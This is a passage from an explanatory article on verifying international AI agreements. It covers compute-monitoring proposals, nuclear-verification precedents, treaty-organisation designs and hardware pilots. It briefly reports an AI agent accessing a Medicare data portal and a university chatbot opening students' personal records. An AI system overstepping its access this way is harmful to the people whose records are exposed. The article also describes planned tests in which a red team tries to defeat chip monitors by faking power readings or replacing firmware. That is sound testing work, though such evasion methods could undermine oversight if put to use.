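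The plan depends on a strong centre at NIST, but as of November the centre had no permanent leader. IFP proposes giving it at least $84 million a year, more than five times its fiscal 2026 funding. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) instead suggests a separate US government verification project, which would use a defence contract to bring in NVIDIA's expertise and might include British partners.

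Either way, China might not trust equipment that the US government had helped to design. IFP acknowledges this in a footnote but thinks speed probably matters more than international support. The seismologists instead designed their network jointly, which took about twenty years.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a possible compromise in which each side would build its own simple monitoring devices and the two sides would compare the results, so neither would have to trust the other's chips. Guards and inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody tampered with the wiring. According to the draft, governments and companies would probably accept such a system only if it cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For the $4 billion of chips in the example training run, those limits would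 be $400 million and $40 million.

### The Australian proposal

In September 2026, a Lowy Institute article proposed a programme linking the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office with the AI Safety Institute. Neither has a mandate to verify AI agreements. The office researches verification techniques with universities and national laboratories, and its staff have practical knowledge of how a treaty works. The institute has contacts with frontier developers and foreign institutes, but is not backed by AI-specific legislation.

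The article proposes that the government fund a research programme, which both bodies would plan and universities, start-ups and data-centre operators could join. Researchers could try power monitoring in some of the country's 160 data centres. Another 90 are in development, and their operators could install monitoring equipment during construction.

All of this assumes that operators will volunteer. It also needs new money, because the AI institute's four-year budget is about US$20 million. That might not even buy the prototype cluster that IFP describes, so Australian researchers would probably have to borrow commercial machines.

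Australia may be closing the legal gap. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has proposed AI safety mandates, according to the AIMN's *Monash experts* (10 November 2026). The government has also proposed an AI safety regulator, after an AI agent accessed a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. A regulator that could demand companies' records would make Australia much better able to check its own declarations under a treaty.

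### Are states without frontier developers better verifiers?

The main argument for Australia as a verifier is that it has no frontier developer that it might favour or help by sharing a rival's secrets. The Lowy Institute article adds that Australia hosts 21 of the CTBTO's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country, and that in 1996 it took the deadlocked test ban treaty to the UN General Assembly.

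This record is relevant but easy to overrate. Australia hosts so many stations partly because few other countries could cover the Indian and Southern Oceans. Its success in 1996 was diplomatic, and by then an international group had spent twenty years working on how to monitor a ban.

A country can have a stake in verification even if it has no frontier developer. Australia, for example, is allied with the United States, has an agreement with Anthropic, and has a growing data-centre industry that strict inspections might deter. IFP points out that American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of compute in other countries. Some apparently neutral states would therefore have to open their own data centres to inspectors.

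Experience is a bigger problem, because a country without frontier developers has few engineers who have run a large training cluster. Australia could borrow engineers from American companies, but would then lose some of the independence that made it attractive. It would also depend on NVIDIA for chip designs and on developers for access to unreleased models.

Britain and Norway have tried a similar partnership on nuclear disarmament. From 2007 they studied whether a state without nuclear weapons could help confirm that another state had dismantled a warhead. Britain could not let the Norwegians learn how to build one, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help others get the bomb.

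In June 2009 Britain and Norway staged an inspection in Norway and swapped roles. Norwegians played the nuclear-armed state, and British specialists played the inspectors. The inspectors followed a mock bomb through dismantlement using seals, cameras and radiation detectors, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. The swap let the Norwegians practise protecting secrets without being told any real ones. In a second exercise in Britain in 2010, Norwegians inspected a British host.

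The partners also designed a detector together that measured the radiation from a closed container and showed only a green or red light. Inspectors could learn whether the contents matched the declaration without seeing the measurements. Because both countries had worked on the detector, each could check that it neither leaked secrets nor gave false results. In 2017 Sweden and the United States joined them for a larger exercise at a British air base.

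The exercises showed that a non-nuclear state can do useful work on access rules and equipment. But Norway already had research reactors and radiation specialists, and the inspectors never had to tell a real warhead from a decoy. Both countries also belong to NATO, so the exercises provide little evidence about whether Russia would accept Norwegian inspectors or whether China would accept Australian ones.

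Australia could copy the exchange of roles. Its data-centre operators could host visiting inspectors while running a model with published weights, and its own inspectors could then visit a British or Singaporean site. Each country would learn both to inspect and to protect a data centre.

### An AI group of scientific experts

An AI equivalent of the Group of Scientific Experts could design a system for measuring what large data centres do. It could leave diplomats to negotiate any limit on training, as the group's seismologists did with the test ban.

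The UN's new scientific panel on AI, for which Guterres has recommended 40 experts, has a different purpose: to help close the "AI knowledge gap" and assess the technology's effects on economies and societies, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Its members serve as individuals, whereas the seismologists represented governments and often came from institutions with their own seismic stations, so they could test what they had designed.

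IFP proposes that the ten members of the international network of AI institutes work with institutes in other countries, including China, to agree on verification techniques. The members already know how to run joint tests of models, but they would have to bring in electrical engineers, chip specialists and people who run supercomputers, because most of the institutes were set up to test models rather than data centres.

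A group like this could start without every major power, as the seismologists did before the Soviet Union joined them. But designing a system without China would be risky, since Chinese experts who joined later might want to reopen the main design choices. In 2018 and 2019, a UN group that included Americans, Russians and Chinese discussed how to verify nuclear disarmament, so such meetings are possible even when relations are poor. That group produced a report but ran no experiments.

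The slow pace that suited seismology would be a problem for AI. The seismologists ran their first worldwide test eight years after their first meeting. An AI group would need permission to run small trials within months and to change its methods without seeking government approval each time.

### A new treaty organisation

Andersson Sundén and colleagues look further ahead, to a multilateral treaty that would create a new organisation rather than give verification to the IAEA. They consider bilateral exchanges insufficient now that AI is a worldwide industry. The organisation would run a worldwide monitoring network modelled on the CTBTO's and an inspectorate like the OPCW's, which deals with private industry. Inspectors would follow up unusual readings and requests from member states, and would routinely visit the most important sites.

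The proposal assumes that a treaty exists and that members are willing to share data about their power grids and cloud companies. Some of the network's data would come from voluntary reporting, which a state that wanted to cheat could stop.

Staffing would be difficult too, because an inspectorate of 150 would have three times as many people as now work on verifying AI compute. Most of the inspectors could come from other trades, but they would need training. If governments waited until the treaty took effect to start that training, they would be more rushed than the OPCW was in early 1997. They could avoid this by setting up a preparatory commission with a training budget as soon as they signed.

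Smaller countries have a further reason for caution. *Who watches the watchers*, an analysis of 128 past arms control agreements, found that monitors' powers and members' burdens have tended to grow together, while members' power to contest the findings has lagged behind. It warns that poorer countries could carry the burden of AI monitoring without any authority over it. Automatic inspections would make this worse for a country with no experts, which could not show that an alarm had an innocent cause. The organisation would have to train national staff as well as its own, as the CTBTO does.

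### Pilots in working data centres

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes trial inspections before states create an international agency. To protect trade secrets, inspectors would visit only the largest clusters. They might examine only a few randomly chosen chips or racks, to check for tampering with the remote monitoring.

The current pilots are much smaller. Lucid Computing is fitting monitors to two servers, with 16 NVIDIA H100 chips between them, at a government-funded research institute in Europe. The servers will continue their normal work. The monitors have to check claims about where the chips are, what they are being used for and which model they have loaded.

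The institute's own team will try to defeat the monitors, for example by faking power readings or replacing firmware. Lucid will not see the test plan in advance. The two sides agree on publication rules before testing starts, so the results will be published even if the monitors fail. The project lasts 18 months and has not reported results yet.

One of Lucid's goals is to estimate a chip's computation from its power use to within 10%. That would be useful, but on a run of 10^27 operations, a 10% error could hide ten runs of the size that developers must report to the European Commission. Lucid acknowledges that nobody knows how to extend the system from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that it cannot detect undeclared chips.

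Amodo is building a pilot that records network traffic on a rack of H200 chips and reruns samples of the chips' work, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo hasn't published results from the pilot.

In a demonstration, Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined inspected a piece of code together and then ran it on private data from more than one of them, without revealing the data to each other. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, says they could use this method at scale today, though he would not trust it with state secrets. *AViD Workshop 2026*, however, describes current confidential computing as generally impractical for running the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. The demonstration therefore shows that a developer and an auditor can both keep secrets during a test,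 but not that they could do so with any model at any scale.

Most of the money for newcomers is charitable and fairly modest. The workshop's organisers offered quick research grants, and the funder Coefficient Giving ran an incubator for people who wanted to start or join organisations in the field. IFP offered $10,000 for each successful proposal, plus help finding funds and a team. Amodo, Lucid and RAND were hiring. These efforts could easily double a field of 50 people, but their funding is tiny compared with what the United States spent on Vela Uniform.

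### Reasons to wait, or to do something else

Some people who want stronger oversight think a treaty is the wrong thing to prepare for. *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (August, 2026) argues that a pause is unlikely because no company or country can risk stopping first. August, a professional AI auditor, wants each country to register frontier models before deployment, set legal deadlines for reporting incidents and send independent auditors into developers' testing environments.

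One of August's audits suggests that much basic work remains. A university's chatbot had been opening students' personal records, and the engineers fixed the fault without officially recording it. A country whose organisations keep no such records is not ready to make reliable declarations to a rival. August's measures would also help with a treaty by giving national officials practice in reading developers' records.

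Preparation could also be premature because nobody knows what a treaty would limit. Amodo asks companies and governments for guidance on this, since some tools can check only one kind of claim. Engineers might spend years learning to detect training and then find that the parties wanted to limit how models are used. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes avoiding this problem by recording enough evidence to identify every calculation a data centre makes. The host would keep the records and reveal only random samples, inside a secure room. But recording more would also expose the host to greater losses if the system's security failed.

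IFP answers the same objection by favouring measures that would be useful even if AI research never becomes dangerous. For example, businesses would like proof that they are getting the model they paid for, and Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that could provide it. Training people is also a safer investment than buying equipment, because a specialist who learns to find tampering in one kind of monitor can apply much of that skill to the next.

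The United States might not need an agreement. Scher and Thiergart accept that it could control frontier AI through its own laws, at least for a while, if strict export controls and very good security preserved its lead. IFP estimates that lead over China at only about eight months and thinks better policies might, at best, extend it to more than two years. That might be enough time to develop verification, but only if somebody used it to do so.

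The two countries could also verify an agreement by watching each other with their own satellites and spies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how the arms control agreements of the early 1970s relied on this kind of monitoring after Moscow objected to inspections. It could work for a limit on the number of large data centres, but not for the reference case, which depends on what the chips are computing.

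IFP wants American intelligence agencies to improve their monitoring of foreign compute in case leaders reach a deal before better verification methods are ready. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a draft treaty that protects each side's right to monitor the other, in language from the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and also gives both governments the declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. American and Chinese analysts could then compare the inspectors' findings with intelligence from their own satellites and informants.
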